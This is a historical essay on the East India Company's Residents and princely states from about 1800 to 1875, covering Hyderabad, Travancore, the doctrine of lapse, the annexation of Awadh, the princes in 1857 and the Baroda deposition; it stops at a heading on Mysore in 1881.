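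Early in the nineteenth century, political officers adopted diplomatic uniforms, partly to make their dress distinct from the varied clothing worn at the courts. The Company also used titles to weaken the Mughal emperor. It encouraged Ghazi-ud-din Haidar, whose family had governed Awadh as the emperor's deputies, to proclaim himself king in 1819. In 1843 the governor-general, Lord Ellenborough, stopped British officials from offering the emperor customary gifts.

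In 1830 the emperor tried to defend what remained of his position by sending Calcutta a list of charges against Francis Hawkins, the acting Resident at Delhi. Fisher found no evidence that the Company relieved Hawkins of his palace duties as a result, though another historian has written that it did.

Court ritual is an unreliable guide to who was in control. When Company rule ended in 1858, the British at Hyderabad still took off their shoes and sat on the floor before the Nizam, even though Residents had been interfering in the choice of his ministers for more than fifty years.

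### Hyderabad, 1800 to 1829

The Company promised in article 15 of the treaty of 1800 to leave the Nizam's internal affairs alone. Kirkpatrick, the Resident, did not yet need to break that promise, because the chief minister, Aristu Jah, had helped make the alliance and supported it.

Nizam Ali Khan died in August 1803, and his son Sikandar Jah at once signed a paper confirming all the existing treaties. Unlike in Awadh in 1775, the Company preferred to keep the dead ruler's terms, and declared that both sides would observe them "until the end of time". An additional article of January 1804 gave each side's troops access to the other's territory and forts during a joint war, though the Nizam was unlikely to march an army into Madras.

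Aristu Jah died a few months later. Wellesley's government wanted to replace him with Mir Alam, a former envoy to Calcutta whom Aristu Jah had driven from office. It argued that the alliance could not work under a hostile minister, and Sikandar Jah gave way. The argument had some merit, since the chief minister handled the troops' pay and all business with the Resident. But almost any important official could obstruct the alliance, so the argument left article 15 with very little effect.

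The Nizam then turned to a favourite, Raja Mahipat Ram, who opposed Mir Alam and the British. Barlow, by then governor-general, disliked interference but would not risk losing Hyderabad, so he made the Nizam send Mahipat Ram away from court.

After Mir Alam died in 1808, the Nizam and the Company compromised on a new chief minister. The Nizam chose Munir-ul-Mulk, and the Company accepted him on condition that he sign an undertaking to stay out of government business, which his deputy, Chandu Lal, would run. Chandu Lal was a Hindu official with long experience in revenue administration but little support among Hyderabad's Muslim nobles, so he depended on the British. He kept their support by finding money for the army, and he remained in power until 1843, outlasting Munir-ul-Mulk and half a dozen Residents.

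The Nizam's army was becoming more expensive. Under the treaty of 1800 he had to supply 6,000 infantry and 9,000 cavalry of his own in a joint war, besides paying for the subsidiary force. The British complained that the Nizam's own troops were useless. After a mutiny in 1812, Russell reorganised some of the infantry under British officers, and they became the core of a second British-led army, later called the Hyderabad Contingent. The Nizam paid for it, although no treaty required him to keep such a force in peacetime.

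Chandu Lal borrowed much of the money from William Palmer and Company, a Hyderabad bank founded in 1814 by the Anglo-Indian son of a former Resident at Poona. An act of Parliament barred British subjects from lending to Indian rulers without official permission, but the government of the Marquess of Hastings, governor-general from 1813 to 1823, exempted the firm in 1816. One of the partners, Sir William Rumbold, had married Hastings's ward. The bank advanced the Contingent's pay and took the revenue of certain districts as security. Russell never formally guaranteed the loans, but he approved the arrangement, and lenders and borrowers both assumed he backed it. The troops now received their pay on time, but the Nizam's debts grew.

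In 1820 Hastings approved a new loan of 60 lakh rupees from the bank to the Nizam. Charles Metcalfe, who replaced Russell that year, concluded that much of it was old debt under a new name, with a large bonus for the partners. After a long quarrel between Metcalfe and Hastings, the Company paid off the bank in 1823. To cover the payment, the Nizam permanently gave up the 7 lakh a year that the Company owed him for the Northern Circars, in return for a lump sum of about 117 lakh. Most of the lump sum went to settle a debt that had grown largely out of the cost of British-led troops. The bank failed in 1824, and Fisher notes that some of the Residency's Indian employees lost money they had invested in it.

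The debt also affected the countryside. Chandu Lal sold the right to collect revenue to contractors, who took as much as they could before someone outbid them, and villagers fled or rebelled. Russell recognised that the British connection was one of the main causes of Hyderabad's decline, but his remedy was more British control. In 1820, twenty years after article 15, he arranged for British officers to supervise the districts. Metcalfe extended the scheme, using the officers to fix what each village owed and to hear complaints against collectors, which placed them between the Nizam's government and his peasants.

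This control could also shrink. When Sikandar Jah died in 1829, his successor, Nasir-ud-daula, asked the Company to remove the British officers from the districts. Lord William Bentinck, then governor-general, agreed. Chandu Lal stayed in office and the contractors returned.

### Travancore, 1805 to 1814

Travancore's diwan, Velu Thampi, at first worked closely with the Resident, Colin Macaulay. In 1804 the state's Nair soldiers mutinied against a cut in their allowances, and Macaulay supported the diwan against them. The treaty of 1805 then raised the yearly subsidy to about 8 lakh rupees and let the Company take over part of the administration if it thought the payments were in danger. Velu Thampi soon fell behind, and Macaulay pressed him for the arrears and wanted him out of office.

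The diwan allied with the chief minister of neighbouring Cochin. In late December 1808 their men attacked Macaulay's house at Cochin, but he hid and escaped to a British ship. In January, at Kundara, Velu Thampi called on the people to fight, warning that the Company would seize the temples and tax even salt. Large numbers answered, but the Company's troops beat them at Quilon and broke through the fortified lines in the south in February 1809. Velu Thampi killed himself as his pursuers closed in. The British authorities in Travancore hung his body on a public gibbet, and the governor-general, Lord Minto, condemned the act as barbarous.

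John Munro became Resident in 1810. The maharaja died that year, and a male relative, Kerala Varma, claimed the throne. Munro examined the family's rules of descent, which followed the female line, and decided in favour of a young woman, Gowri Lakshmi Bayi. The British removed Kerala Varma from the state. In 1811 Lakshmi Bayi dismissed her diwan and asked Munro to take the post himself.

For the next three years Munro was both Resident and diwan, which was about as close to direct rule as a state could get while keeping its sovereign. He took judicial powers away from the local revenue officers, set up separate courts and paid off the state's debts to the Company.

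Lakshmi Bayi was more than a figurehead. She faced a dangerous rival, a treasury in debt and a treaty under which the Company could take over the administration. She secured the throne for her own line by appealing to the British for protection, and in 1813 she had a son who could inherit it. The following year Munro handed the office of diwan to an Indian, though he stayed on as Resident until 1819. Travancore had lost much of its army as a result of Velu Thampi's revolt, which also left the Company in a stronger position. Lakshmi Bayi's cooperation saved the dynasty, which still ruled in 1947.

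### What the Residents could not control

Many Residents felt less powerful than the cases of Hyderabad and Travancore suggest. Wilkinson's thesis, *The Residents of the British East India Company at Indian royal courts*, uses the papers of a dozen Residents from 1798 to 1818 to describe a long series of improvisations, with disputes over force, money and trust. Her later book, *Empire of Influence*, also covers their problems with information. Residents distrusted rumour but could not ignore it, especially when people in the streets talked of British brutality. They wrote to Calcutta for instructions and often got no reply.

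The Asian Review of Books' review of *Empire of Influence* describes a case from Hyderabad in 1808, when the Resident, Thomas Sydenham, invited the Nizam, Sikandar Jah, to an entertainment. The Nizam had seemed to look forward to it, then refused to come. Sydenham traced the refusal to a rumour that the Company meant to depose the Nizam in favour of his brother. Pressing the invitation would look like setting a trap, but dropping it would seem to confirm the rumour. Sydenham instead spread a counter-rumour that he found the Nizam's fears ridiculous. The Nizam had some reason to worry, since Shore had replaced a nawab of Awadh with a relative only ten years before.

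At Lucknow in 1816, the nawab asked the governor-general for a dead relative's property at Fyzabad. The Resident, Richard Strachey, delivered a letter refusing the request. The nawab then held public celebrations as if he had won, and soon everyone believed he had. Although Strachey could control the letter's wording, he could not control how the city understood it, and a public correction would have humiliated an ally.

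These cases come largely from the Residents' own letters, and a Resident who wanted more troops or a bigger allowance had good reason to stress his difficulties. Wilkinson notes that Residents sometimes misrepresented what they were doing. The evidence that they depended on munshis is still strong, because staff records show it too. Few Residents could write the elaborate Persian that courts expected, so munshis drafted their letters. Munshis also explained etiquette and arranged meetings, including Mountstuart Elphinstone's first with the raja of Nagpur in January 1804. One munshi, Ali Naqi Khan, worked for Baillie for thirty years.

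Fisher collected information on 523 Indian employees of the Residencies and found no sign that the British matched a munshi's religious community to that of the ruler. Highly placed men are over-represented among the 523 because messengers and guards left fewer traces. One munshi, Khair al-Din, claimed in his own history that he had persuaded Sindhia to accept a British Residency at Poona. He also wrote that he had left the service because of illness, though the Resident had dismissed him. The British suspected munshis of selling access and information, and could dismiss them over such charges while keeping the Residents who had relied on them.

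The Company's officials also disagreed about how a Resident should behave. Elphinstone, writing from Poona, thought Indian rulers needed "authoritative interference" because their weakness and greed kept creating crises. He did not mention that the Company contributed to these crises, since a ruler who had given up his army and his other allies was bound to need British help more often. Elphinstone's superiors generally preferred conciliation, at least on paper. Sir John Malcolm, who ran central India after the last Maratha war, told his officers to strengthen the rulers, keep out of ordinary business and interpret treaties in the princes' favour. Panikkar found that political officers did not follow these instructions.

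Money also caused quarrels. Residents argued that they needed fine houses, processions and presents to be taken seriously, but the accountants in Calcutta and London wanted receipts. At Hyderabad, Kirkpatrick got the Nizam to pay for a colonnaded mansion. Alexander Walker, a Resident at Baroda, disputed his salary for at least nine years. According to *Indirect Rule in the British Empire*, he refused a settlement of 30,000 rupees and finally won his back pay with 8 per cent interest.

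Rulers exploited these divisions by appealing to the Resident's superiors. Ghazi-ud-din Haidar of Awadh complained to Hastings about Baillie's interference in 1814, just as Hastings was asking him for a large loan to fund a war with Nepal. The nawab withdrew the complaint under pressure, but Hastings removed Baillie the next year. In 1830 the Mughal emperor bypassed the government in Calcutta and sent the Bengali reformer Rammohan Roy to London to ask for a larger allowance.

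The British intervened most in the states with which they had the oldest connections, and Panikkar names Awadh, Hyderabad and Travancore. The Company interfered less with newer allies. Gulab Singh, who acquired Kashmir under a treaty with the British in 1846, refused to have a Resident, and the British did not install one until 1885.

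## Misrule, lapse and annexation, 1818 to 1857

Until 1817 the Company needed some of its allies as a defence against the Marathas, but a year later it had no such enemy left in central or western India. It had mobilised to destroy the Pindaris, mounted raiders protected by several Maratha chiefs. In November 1817 Sindhia reluctantly signed a treaty to help. The governor-general, the Marquess of Hastings, called it "a bitter drench for him" in a diary that Muir (1915) reprints in *The Making of British India*. The treaty also released the Company from its 1805 promise not to ally with states over which the Marathas claimed rights. The Peshwa, the raja of Nagpur and Holkar's government then took up arms, and the Company defeated all three. It deposed the Peshwa and annexed most of his land.

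### Subordinate co-operation

The Company could now make treaties with the Rajput states of the north-west, which had long paid tribute to the Marathas. Its treaty with Udaipur, signed in January 1818, is typical. The Company promised to protect the state. The maharana, its ruler, agreed to "act in subordinate co-operation" with the British, acknowledge their supremacy, avoid negotiating with other states without their consent and submit disputes to their arbitration. He would remain absolute ruler of his country, and the British would not introduce their jurisdiction there.

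Wellesley's treaties with the Nizam and the Peshwa had bound both sides as equals, at least on paper. The new treaties required "subordinate co-operation" from the rulers, but nobody defined how far that subordination went. Panikkar argues that the phrase could therefore be expanded indefinitely. The government later held that a ruler who had promised subordinate co-operation had to follow any advice it gave him, even on matters the treaty had left to him.

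Hastings had intended something more limited. In his journal for February 1816 he imagined the states as vassals "in substance, though not in name". They would support the British with all their forces and let the British settle quarrels between states, but would keep "perfect internal sovereignty". He also refused to extend the new terms to older allies. When Metcalfe, the Resident at Hyderabad, claimed that British supremacy in India gave the Company a duty to protect the Nizam's subjects, Hastings's government replied in 1822 that no such universal supremacy existed. It said the Company had supremacy only over states that had accepted it by treaty, and that it would be tyranny to treat superior strength over an ally like the Nizam as a right.

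This distinction did not last. Within ten years a governor-general was threatening to depose the king of Awadh, another old ally. By 1849 the directors in London were writing of "the paramount power" and its rights under the general custom of India, although no new treaty with the older allies had given the Company those rights.

### The misrule argument

Officials who wanted to intervene in the states usually argued that they had to stop bad government. Thomas Munro, a Madras officer who later governed that province, had explained in an August 1817 letter to Hastings why an alliance with the Company might cause bad government. He wrote that bad rulers in India normally fell to a palace coup, a rebellion or a foreign conquest, but that a subsidiary force protected them against all three. A protected ruler could neglect his army because strangers defended him, and he could tax his subjects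 harshly because he no longer had to fear them. Munro thought only an unusually able prince would govern well under these conditions, and he predicted that the system would eventually destroy every government it protected.

Metcalfe argued that oppressed people could only emigrate or rebel, and that since the Company protected the Nizam against rebellion, it had to protect his subjects against him. The Company's directors accepted part of this argument in July 1834, acknowledging that their connection with Awadh had sheltered tyranny and made resistance hopeless.

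If the argument is right, a protector has to tolerate bad government, take over, or withdraw its troops and let the ruler face his subjects. In Awadh, after withdrawing its troops, the Company would have had to justify keeping the land it had taken in 1801 to pay for them. Munro himself did not want the Company to annex the states. He thought direct British rule gave people security but degraded them by shutting them out of every high office.

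Hastings's government disagreed with Metcalfe. It admitted that the Nizam governed badly, but asked what right the Company had to decide when misrule was bad enough to justify taking control. It argued that if a strong state could act on vague charges, it would always have an excuse to subjugate a weak one. Dalhousie, who became governor-general in 1848, took much the same view of Hyderabad. He rejected the idea that Britain had a mission to set aside native governments whenever it disapproved of them, and suspected that those who proposed it were often moved by "ambitious greed".

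Other critics blamed British interference for the misrule itself. Henry Lawrence, an experienced political officer, wrote in the *Calcutta Review* in 1845 that interference in Awadh had harmed its court and people and disgraced the British name. He quoted a colleague, Colonel Sutherland, who thought the British had interfered in no other state "so systematically and so uselessly". Lawrence considered Saadat Ali, the nawab who ceded half of Awadh in 1801, ahead of the Bengal government on revenue questions, and attributed his failures largely to how the British had treated him.

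Munro described a ruler with too much security, and Lawrence described one with too little authority to reform anything. Hyderabad under Chandu Lal suffered from both problems and from the cost of the troops. But protection did not always ruin a government. The Company had restricted the raja of Satara, in the western Deccan, more than almost any other prince, yet British officials reported that the raja who reigned from 1839 to 1848 ruled energetically and well. The Company annexed his state when he died.

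### Mysore, 1831

Krishnaraja Wodeyar of Mysore, whom Wellesley had put on the throne as a child, ran into debt after he began to govern for himself. In 1830 his subjects in the Nagar district rebelled against his revenue officials, and Company troops helped put the rising down. The next year Lord William Bentinck, the governor-general, took over the whole administration from the maharaja.

Bentinck relied on the treaty of 1799 to take control of Mysore. The treaty allowed the Company to take over territory if it thought its subsidy was in danger, but Bentinck told the directors in 1834 that the subsidy had been in no immediate danger and that he had acted because of misgovernment. He proposed to give part of the country back, but they refused. The maharaja kept his title and an income, and British commissioners governed Mysore until 1881.

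### The doctrine of lapse

Under the doctrine of lapse, the Company annexed a dependent state if its ruler died without a natural heir, however well he had governed, unless it chose to recognise an adopted one. Dalhousie applied the doctrine most often, but it predated him. The directors had already told their officials that permission to adopt an heir to a state "should be the exception, and not the rule". They had refused permission at Kolaba, on the west coast, which lapsed in 1840, but had granted it to the chief of Sangli as a reward for loyalty. In 1841 the government in Calcutta resolved to give up no "just or honourable" opportunity to gain territory or revenue.

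Satara became the test case. Hastings had created the state in 1819 out of the Peshwa's territory for a descendant of Shivaji, partly to reconcile the Marathas to British rule. In the treaty the Company granted the raja and his "heirs and successors" perpetual sovereignty over it. It deposed the first raja in 1839 for intriguing against its restrictions and enthroned his childless brother, who repeatedly asked permission to adopt. The Resident replied that he had no power to grant it. On 5 April 1848, two hours before he died, the raja adopted a boy he had not previously considered.

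Nobody disputed that the adoption was valid under Hindu law. The boy inherited the raja's personal property and could perform the rites a Hindu father needed from a son after the father's death. According to *Lord Dalhousie's Administration*, a Victorian account that takes the governor-general's side, the officials disagreed about whether he could also inherit the state.

Sir George Clerk, the governor of Bombay, argued that a treaty with a Hindu prince and his successors had to cover adopted sons, because Hindu usage counted them as successors. He conceded that by custom an overlord confirmed an adoption, and that earlier rulers had charged for doing so. But he doubted that the Company could justly treat a right to confirm adoptions as a right to forbid them. He said that many states were subordinate in their foreign relations, and nobody had supposed that this entitled the superior power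 to end them when a ruler left no direct heir. He added that if refusing an adoption was unjust, there was no point in asking whether it was useful.

J. P. Willoughby, a member of Clerk's council, argued the opposing case in what Dalhousie called the textbook on adoption. The Company had conquered Satara and could have kept it, so the raja had only the rights the treaty gave him, and Willoughby did not think these included the right to create an heir. Even if they did, ancient custom required the overlord's consent before an adopted son could succeed to a principality. The late raja had accepted this, Willoughby argued, since he kept asking for consent.

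Dalhousie agreed, reading "heirs and successors" as natural heirs only, and argued that the Company should use its right to refuse an adopted heir. Satara lay across British military communications, its revenue of about 15 lakh rupees a year would be useful, and he believed its people would be safer under British officials than under an unknown boy. In January 1849 the directors ruled that a dependent principality like Satara could not pass to an adopted heir without their government's consent, and that it was generally best to withhold that consent.

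Clerk read the treaty better. A grant in perpetuity to a childless Hindu dynasty's "successors" would naturally include adopted sons, and the British had drafted the wording. Willoughby's point about consent is harder to dismiss, because the raja's own requests support it. But an overlord who usually consented for a fee exercised a much smaller power than one who refused as a matter of policy.

Gangadhar Rao, the raja of Jhansi in Bundelkhand, south of Agra, died on 21 November 1853, a day after adopting a young relative. His widow, Lakshmibai, asked the Company to recognise the boy as heir. Dalhousie refused, arguing that Jhansi had been a dependency of the Peshwa, whose rights the Company had taken over, and that the British had already rejected an adopted heir there in 1835.

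The raja of Nagpur died three weeks after Gangadhar Rao. He had refused to adopt an heir, and Dalhousie maintained that his widows had not adopted one either, so the dispute was over whether the British had the right to dispose of the kingdom, not whether an adoption was valid. The kingdom had existed long before the British defeated it in 1817, but Hastings had then restored it to a boy of the ruling family. One former Resident, Cavendish, therefore regarded it as a British creation. Another, Wilkinson, thought it had the same status as Gwalior, whose ruler could adopt. Mansell, the Resident in 1853, suggested keeping a native government under the late raja's grandmother, who was 74, with half the revenue going to the Company. Dalhousie decided that "policy alone" should settle the matter and annexed the whole kingdom.

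Nagpur also had some of the best cotton land in India, as did neighbouring Berar, which Dalhousie had obtained from the Nizam earlier in 1853 to pay for the Hyderabad Contingent. Panikkar notes that even Dalhousie's admiring biographer, Lee-Warner, attributed the annexations of Satara and Nagpur to imperial considerations, since both lay on the routes linking Bombay with Madras and Calcutta. In February 1856 Dalhousie calculated that all the territory acquired in his eight years, including the Punjab and part of Burma, had added at least £4 million to the annual revenue.

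### Awadh, 1831 to 1856

The Company could not use the doctrine of lapse in Awadh, because the royal family always had an heir. It used misrule as its grounds for intervention instead. In the treaty of 1801 Saadat Ali had promised to set up an administration, run by his own officers, that would make his subjects prosperous and secure. Bentinck told the king in 1831 that if he did not reform, the British would take over the country and make him a state prisoner. In 1834 the directors authorised a temporary takeover, but said that any surplus revenue should go to the royal family and that the king should get his government back after the reforms.

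Low, the Resident, warned that Indians would never believe such a takeover was temporary, and suggested installing a new king instead. The old king died in July 1837, and in September his successor, Muhammad Ali Shah, signed a treaty as he had promised. It let British officers take over any badly governed district, but they would have to account for every rupee and pay the surplus into the king's treasury. The king would also pay 16 lakh rupees a year for a new force under British officers. Low estimated that the king's existing army had grown to 70,000 men, many times the number allowed in 1801.

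The authorities in London annulled the whole treaty in 1838. They pointed out that Awadh had already ceded half its territory to pay for its defence, and they wanted to give the new king a fair chance. The governor-general, Lord Auckland, hoped to change their minds, so in 1839 he told the king only that he no longer had to pay for the new force. The rest of the treaty appeared in an official collection as though it were still in effect, and as late as 1854 the Resident at Lucknow believed it was.

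The confusion reached Parliament. Hansard records that in April 1856 Lord Ellenborough, a former governor-general, told the Lords that the directors had disallowed only the clause about payment. But in July 1838 the Board of Control, the ministers who supervised the Company, had told Parliament that there was no ratified treaty with the king. Whether the 1837 treaty was in force mattered because it would have let the British govern Awadh but not keep its surplus revenue.

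The governor-general, Lord Hardinge, warned Wajid Ali Shah, who came to the throne in 1847, that he had two years to improve his government. Colonel William Sleeman, the Resident from 1849, toured the countryside that winter and described landholders who built forts, plundered their neighbours and bribed officials to leave them alone. He wanted the British to take over the administration but to spend all the revenue on the people and the royal family. He warned that annexation, though profitable, would be politically dangerous.

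Some observers thought the British exaggerated Awadh's misrule. Bishop Reginald Heber, who crossed Awadh in the 1820s, was surprised to find it so well cultivated and doubted that a severely oppressed country could support so many people. An officer named Bird, who had resigned and entered the king's service, attacked Sleeman's tour as a search for evidence to support a decision already made. According to Book Excerptise, a website of extracts from books, he also complained that the king had to pay three lakh rupees for the tour. Bird was defending his employer, but Sleeman mainly recorded abuses, so his account cannot show how common they were.

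Sleeman's successor, James Outram, reported in March 1855 that nothing had improved. Low, by then on the governor-general's council, supported intervention. In June Dalhousie proposed letting the king keep his throne while the Company took all his powers and the surplus revenue. He argued that this was not annexation, though it is hard to see what sovereignty the king would have kept. Panikkar presents him as reluctantly carrying out the directors' policy, which is too generous, since Dalhousie himself proposed taking the revenue and offered to stay in India to complete the takeover.

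The directors' approval reached Calcutta in January 1856. Dalhousie's government moved troops towards Lucknow and instructed Outram to get the king to sign a treaty giving up the government for ever. If the king mentioned the treaty of 1837, Outram was to say that London had annulled it and that officials had accidentally neglected to tell his court.

Outram presented the draft on 4 February and offered 12 lakh rupees a year. Wajid Ali Shah, who had already disarmed his palace guards, replied that treaties were only for equals, put his turban in Outram's hands and refused to sign. Three days later the Company took over the country by proclamation. In the Commons that month, a member read out a report that the Resident John Baillie had written some forty years earlier, while pressing the nawab for a loan. Hansard quotes Baillie's warning that the nawab had begun to suspect the British of planning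 to take his money first and then his dominions.

### The princes and the rising of 1857

In May 1857 Indian soldiers of the Company's Bengal army mutinied at Meerut and seized Delhi. Many of the army's men came from Awadh, where the mutiny became a general revolt. Mukherjee (1980), in *The Rebellion in Awadh, 1857-58*, argues that the first British revenue settlement had broken the mutual dependence between peasants and talukdars, the large landholders who had controlled much of the countryside. British officers dispossessed talukdars and set the revenue demand too high. The king's removal added to the anger, and in July the rebels crowned one of his young sons at Lucknow. Lord Canning, Dalhousie's successor, responded in March 1858 by proclaiming the confiscation of ownership rights to land in Awadh, which Marx, in *The Annexation of Oude* (1858), denounced as a breach of the law of nations.

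Contemporaries disagreed about how much of the wider rising to blame on Dalhousie. In Hansard's *Papers Moved For*, a speaker in the Commons contrasted one Company director, who blamed the outbreak on a madness among the soldiers, with another, Sir Henry Rawlinson, who thought it closer to a national movement. Jackson, in *A Vindication of the Marquis of Dalhousie's Indian Administration* (1865), defended Dalhousie against the charge that his acts had caused general discontent. Dodwell (1932), in *The Cambridge History of India*, argues that Brahman hostility to Western reforms spread through the army and caused the outbreak, and finds no popular support for the soldiers outside Awadh.

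Annexation explains only part of the pattern of revolt in 1857. The Punjab, which the Company had conquered only eight years before, supplied many of the troops who retook Delhi, and Nagpur stayed mostly quiet. But two of the best-known rebel leaders had lost claims under Dalhousie. Lakshmibai governed Jhansi after its garrison mutinied, and she fought the British when they returned. Nana Sahib, who led the rising at Cawnpore, was the adopted son of the last Peshwa, and Dalhousie had refused to let him inherit the Peshwa's pension.

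Most reigning princes stayed on the British side or remained neutral. In a petition against its own abolition, drafted by John Stuart Mill and quoted by The Victorian Web, the Company argued that the heads of the native states had "remained faithful" throughout. The Sikh rulers of Patiala, Jind and Nabha, whom the Company had protected against Ranjit Singh since 1809, helped hold the road from the Punjab to Delhi and sent men to the siege. In Hyderabad the diwan, Salar Jung, kept the state on the British side, and its forces helped drive off an attack on the Residency in July 1857. Kashmir also sent troops, and the begum of Bhopal and the nawab of Rampur helped the British too.

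Sindhia found it harder to keep his soldiers loyal. The British-officered contingent at Gwalior mutinied in June 1857, and he spent months trying to keep it from marching against the British. A year later Lakshmibai and another rebel leader, Tantia Topi, reached Gwalior with their army. Sindhia went out to fight them, but most of his troops changed sides, and he fled to Agra. The British recaptured Gwalior within three weeks and put him back on his throne.

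## Why Britain stopped annexing states after 1857

Parliament ended the Company's rule in 1858, and Lord Canning, the governor-general, became the Crown's first Viceroy. On 1 November he published Queen Victoria's *Proclamation concerning India*, addressed to the princes, chiefs and people of India. In it she accepted all the treaties the Company had made with the princes and promised to keep them. She declared, "We desire no extension of Our present territorial Possessions", and promised to respect the princes' rights, dignity and honour as her own.

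This was a statement of intentions, and the British still annexed Upper Burma in 1886. But they never again annexed a major Indian state, even when they deposed its ruler.

### Reasons for the change

Canning said that the states had acted as breakwaters to a wave that would otherwise have swept the British away. *The Golden Bull of India*, a Spectator article of February 1861, argued that without Gwalior the revolt would have spread from Cawnpore to Bombay, and that without the Nizam the Muslims of the south would have risen. The argument is stronger for Hyderabad, the Nizam's state, than for Gwalior, where many of Sindhia's troops changed sides.

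Gratitude played some part, but the British rewarded the princes unevenly. They gave the Nizam back the Raichur district but kept Berar, which he wanted more. Holkar received no recognition. The Chamber of Princes' *The British Crown & the Indian States*, a statement of the princes' case prepared for the 1928–29 inquiry, blames this omission on the personal hostility of one official, Henry Durand.

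The rising had also cost about £40 million, according to *The Empire in India* (1864) by Evans Bell, a British officer who opposed annexation. Britain was then keeping some 75,000 British soldiers in India and losing about 5,000 of them a year to death or disease. Bell argued that a prince kept order in his own territory, so the British could withdraw their troops from it in an emergency, but that they had to leave a garrison in any state they annexed. He also claimed that every province Dalhousie took had run at a loss. Dalhousie had valued his acquisitions at £4 million a year, but that was revenue rather than profit, so both men may have been right.

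Canning was also thinking about future wars. If a foreign enemy threatened India, or Britain needed its troops elsewhere, he wrote, "one of our best mainstays will be found in these Native States". But the British first had to convince the princes that they were not waiting for an excuse to take their land.

Later officials valued the princes' hold over their subjects. Lord Lytton, who became Viceroy in 1876, called the Indian peasantry "an inert mass" that would follow its own chiefs, however tyrannical, rather than its British benefactors. He pointed to northern Italy, where Austria had looked after the peasants but snubbed the nobles. When the nobles conspired against Austrian rule, the peasants did not defend it.

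Many officials gave up annexation reluctantly. Durand pressed for the annexation of Dhar, in central India, until the Company's directors and two successive secretaries of state had refused. Samuel Laing, a former finance member of the Viceroy's council, told the Commons in 1868 that keeping the states was "a doubtful policy" except where treaties required it. The army also still feared the princes. In 1867 the Viceroy, Sir John Lawrence, made Sindhia disperse the drilled troops he had gathered at his capital, although Sindhia's treaty allowed them.

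### Canning's despatch and the adoption sanads

Canning set out his policy in a despatch of 30 April 1860. As the Indian States Committee summarised it, the British would preserve the states by recognising the princes' power to adopt heirs, and would intervene in good time to prevent or stop flagrant misgovernment.

Canning meant these two principles to work together. Dalhousie had believed that the treaties barred him from meddling inside a state such as Hyderabad, and the Chamber of Princes argues that this was why he preferred to abolish states. Once Canning had given up abolition, he needed another way to deal with bad rulers, so the princes could expect more interference even though they were safer from annexation.

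Canning proposed that Muslim rulers, whose law does not treat adopted sons as heirs, should have the right to choose a successor from among their sons or, if they had none, their other relatives. The secretary of state, Sir Charles Wood, accepted the despatch in July but insisted on the eldest son's right to inherit. The Spectator thought this would spoil the concession for Muslim princes, because a son who could not lose his inheritance might be tempted to poison his father to get it sooner.

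Canning then issued sanads to about 140 of the more important rulers. Bell prints a translation of the one for the raja of Cochin, on the south-west coast. In it, the British promised to recognise and confirm a successor adopted under Hindu law and the custom of his family if the raja or any later ruler had no natural heir. The promise would last "so long as your House is loyal to the Crown" and faithful to its treaties and other engagements.

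The British would decide for themselves whether a ruler had been loyal. Canning had already said he could still impose "the highest penalties, even confiscation" for disloyalty or a flagrant breach of engagements, and he reserved the right to take over a badly governed state temporarily. In 1859, before he announced any of this, the Queen had asked for a more judicial way of deciding when to take over a state. Wood suggested one, but Canning objected. She then invited Canning to propose his own, and the Chamber of Princes could not find out what he replied.

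The princes regarded the sanads as recognising a right they already had. Clerk had argued much the same over Satara, but Dalhousie had overruled him, so a written promise from the Crown was still worth having. The Spectator expected the British to keep expanding through "the annexation not of lands but powers". It predicted that the princes would lose control of commercial law and the power to execute people without trial, and would become something like British peers.

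### Baroda, 1873 to 1875

Tonk, a Muslim state in Rajputana, was an early test. Lawrence's government accused the nawab of abetting murder, deposed him and put his infant heir on the throne. The dynasty survived, but the British took some of its territory.

The Baroda case attracted far more attention. Malhar Rao became Gaekwar in November 1870, and Colonel Robert Phayre arrived as Resident in March 1873. Phayre repeatedly complained to his superiors about the Gaekwar's government. That winter the Viceroy, Lord Northbrook, appointed a commission under Colonel Richard Meade to investigate. The report of the Baroda Enquiry Commission contains long lists of grievances from individuals and groups, including some that the commissioners did not investigate.

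Malhar Rao protested that his relationship with the British did not permit such an inquiry. Northbrook replied that the treaties justified it and that it rested "also on other foundations", a claim that later Viceroys took much further. His main argument was that the British shared responsibility for the misrule of any government they upheld. The British troops of the subsidiary force defended Baroda, guarded the Gaekwar and enforced his authority, and Northbrook would not use them "to protect any one in a course of wrong-doing". He said he had no wish to manage the details of Baroda's administration, but would step in if the Gaekwar allowed gross misgovernment or failed to protect life and property.

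Metcalfe had made the same argument about Hyderabad fifty years earlier. Northbrook did not answer the objection Hastings's government had raised then, since his own government would still be the only judge of how much misrule was too much.

Northbrook's *Minute by His Excellency the Viceroy* dates Meade's report to 25 February 1874. According to an official history in the Qatar Digital Library, the government then advised the Gaekwar on reforms and gave him eighteen months to carry them out. Before the time was up, someone tried to poison Phayre. Sir Lewis Pelly and a senior Bombay policeman found grounds for suspecting the Gaekwar. In January 1875 the British arrested him in his palace and held him at the Residency under a European guard.

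Northbrook decided on a public inquiry by three British and three Indian commissioners, with the chief justice of Bengal presiding. The Spectator found only one precedent, the trial of the last Mughal emperor after the rising. The Chamber of Princes suggests that the procedure may have grown out of the Queen's request of 1859. Serjeant Ballantine, a well-known London barrister, defended the Gaekwar. Buckland's *Dictionary of Indian Biography* records that the three British members found him guilty and the three Indian members did not.

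In April The Spectator argued that the absence of a verdict had to count as an acquittal. It also said Northbrook had caused his own difficulties. He could have treated the matter as political and decided it privately, on evidence he could not publish. That would have been simpler, but it would hardly have reassured the other princes.

Northbrook deposed Malhar Rao on 23 April 1875. Because the commissioners had disagreed, the government said it was not relying on their report and gave general misgovernment as its reason. This was a weak position, because the government had given the Gaekwar eighteen months to reform, and even if they had begun on the day Meade reported, they would have run until August. The government had also suspended him during that time on a charge it failed to establish.

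The government preserved Baroda as a princely state after deposing Malhar Rao. The Spectator's *News of the Week* reported that the proclamation excluded his infant son, born five months after his parents' marriage. Instead, the government would choose another member of the family, and the previous Gaekwar's widow would adopt him. Dalhousie had refused to let adopted boys inherit states, but Northbrook used an adoption to install the boy he wanted. The new Gaekwar, Sayaji Rao, reigned until 1939. During his minority, Sir Madhava Rao, a former diwan of Travancore, ran the government.

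This arrangement gave the British much of what they would have gained by annexing Baroda. A minister they trusted had several years to reform the administration, the state's own revenue would pay for the reforms, and the new ruler owed the British his throne. Dalhousie had provoked all the other dynasties in India, and the British avoided doing so again. Holkar distinguished between the ruler and the state when he told a British officer that "the person for the time being is little" and that what counted was the state and its rights.

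The princes remained uneasy. The Prince of Wales, who toured India in 1875–76, wrote to the Queen that he was struck by the "rude and rough manner" in which political officers treated them. In the late 1880s the British accused the maharaja of Kashmir of corresponding with Russia and transferred his powers to a council under the Resident, though he kept his title. They later dropped the accusation because it rested on false information.

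### The return of Mysore, 1881

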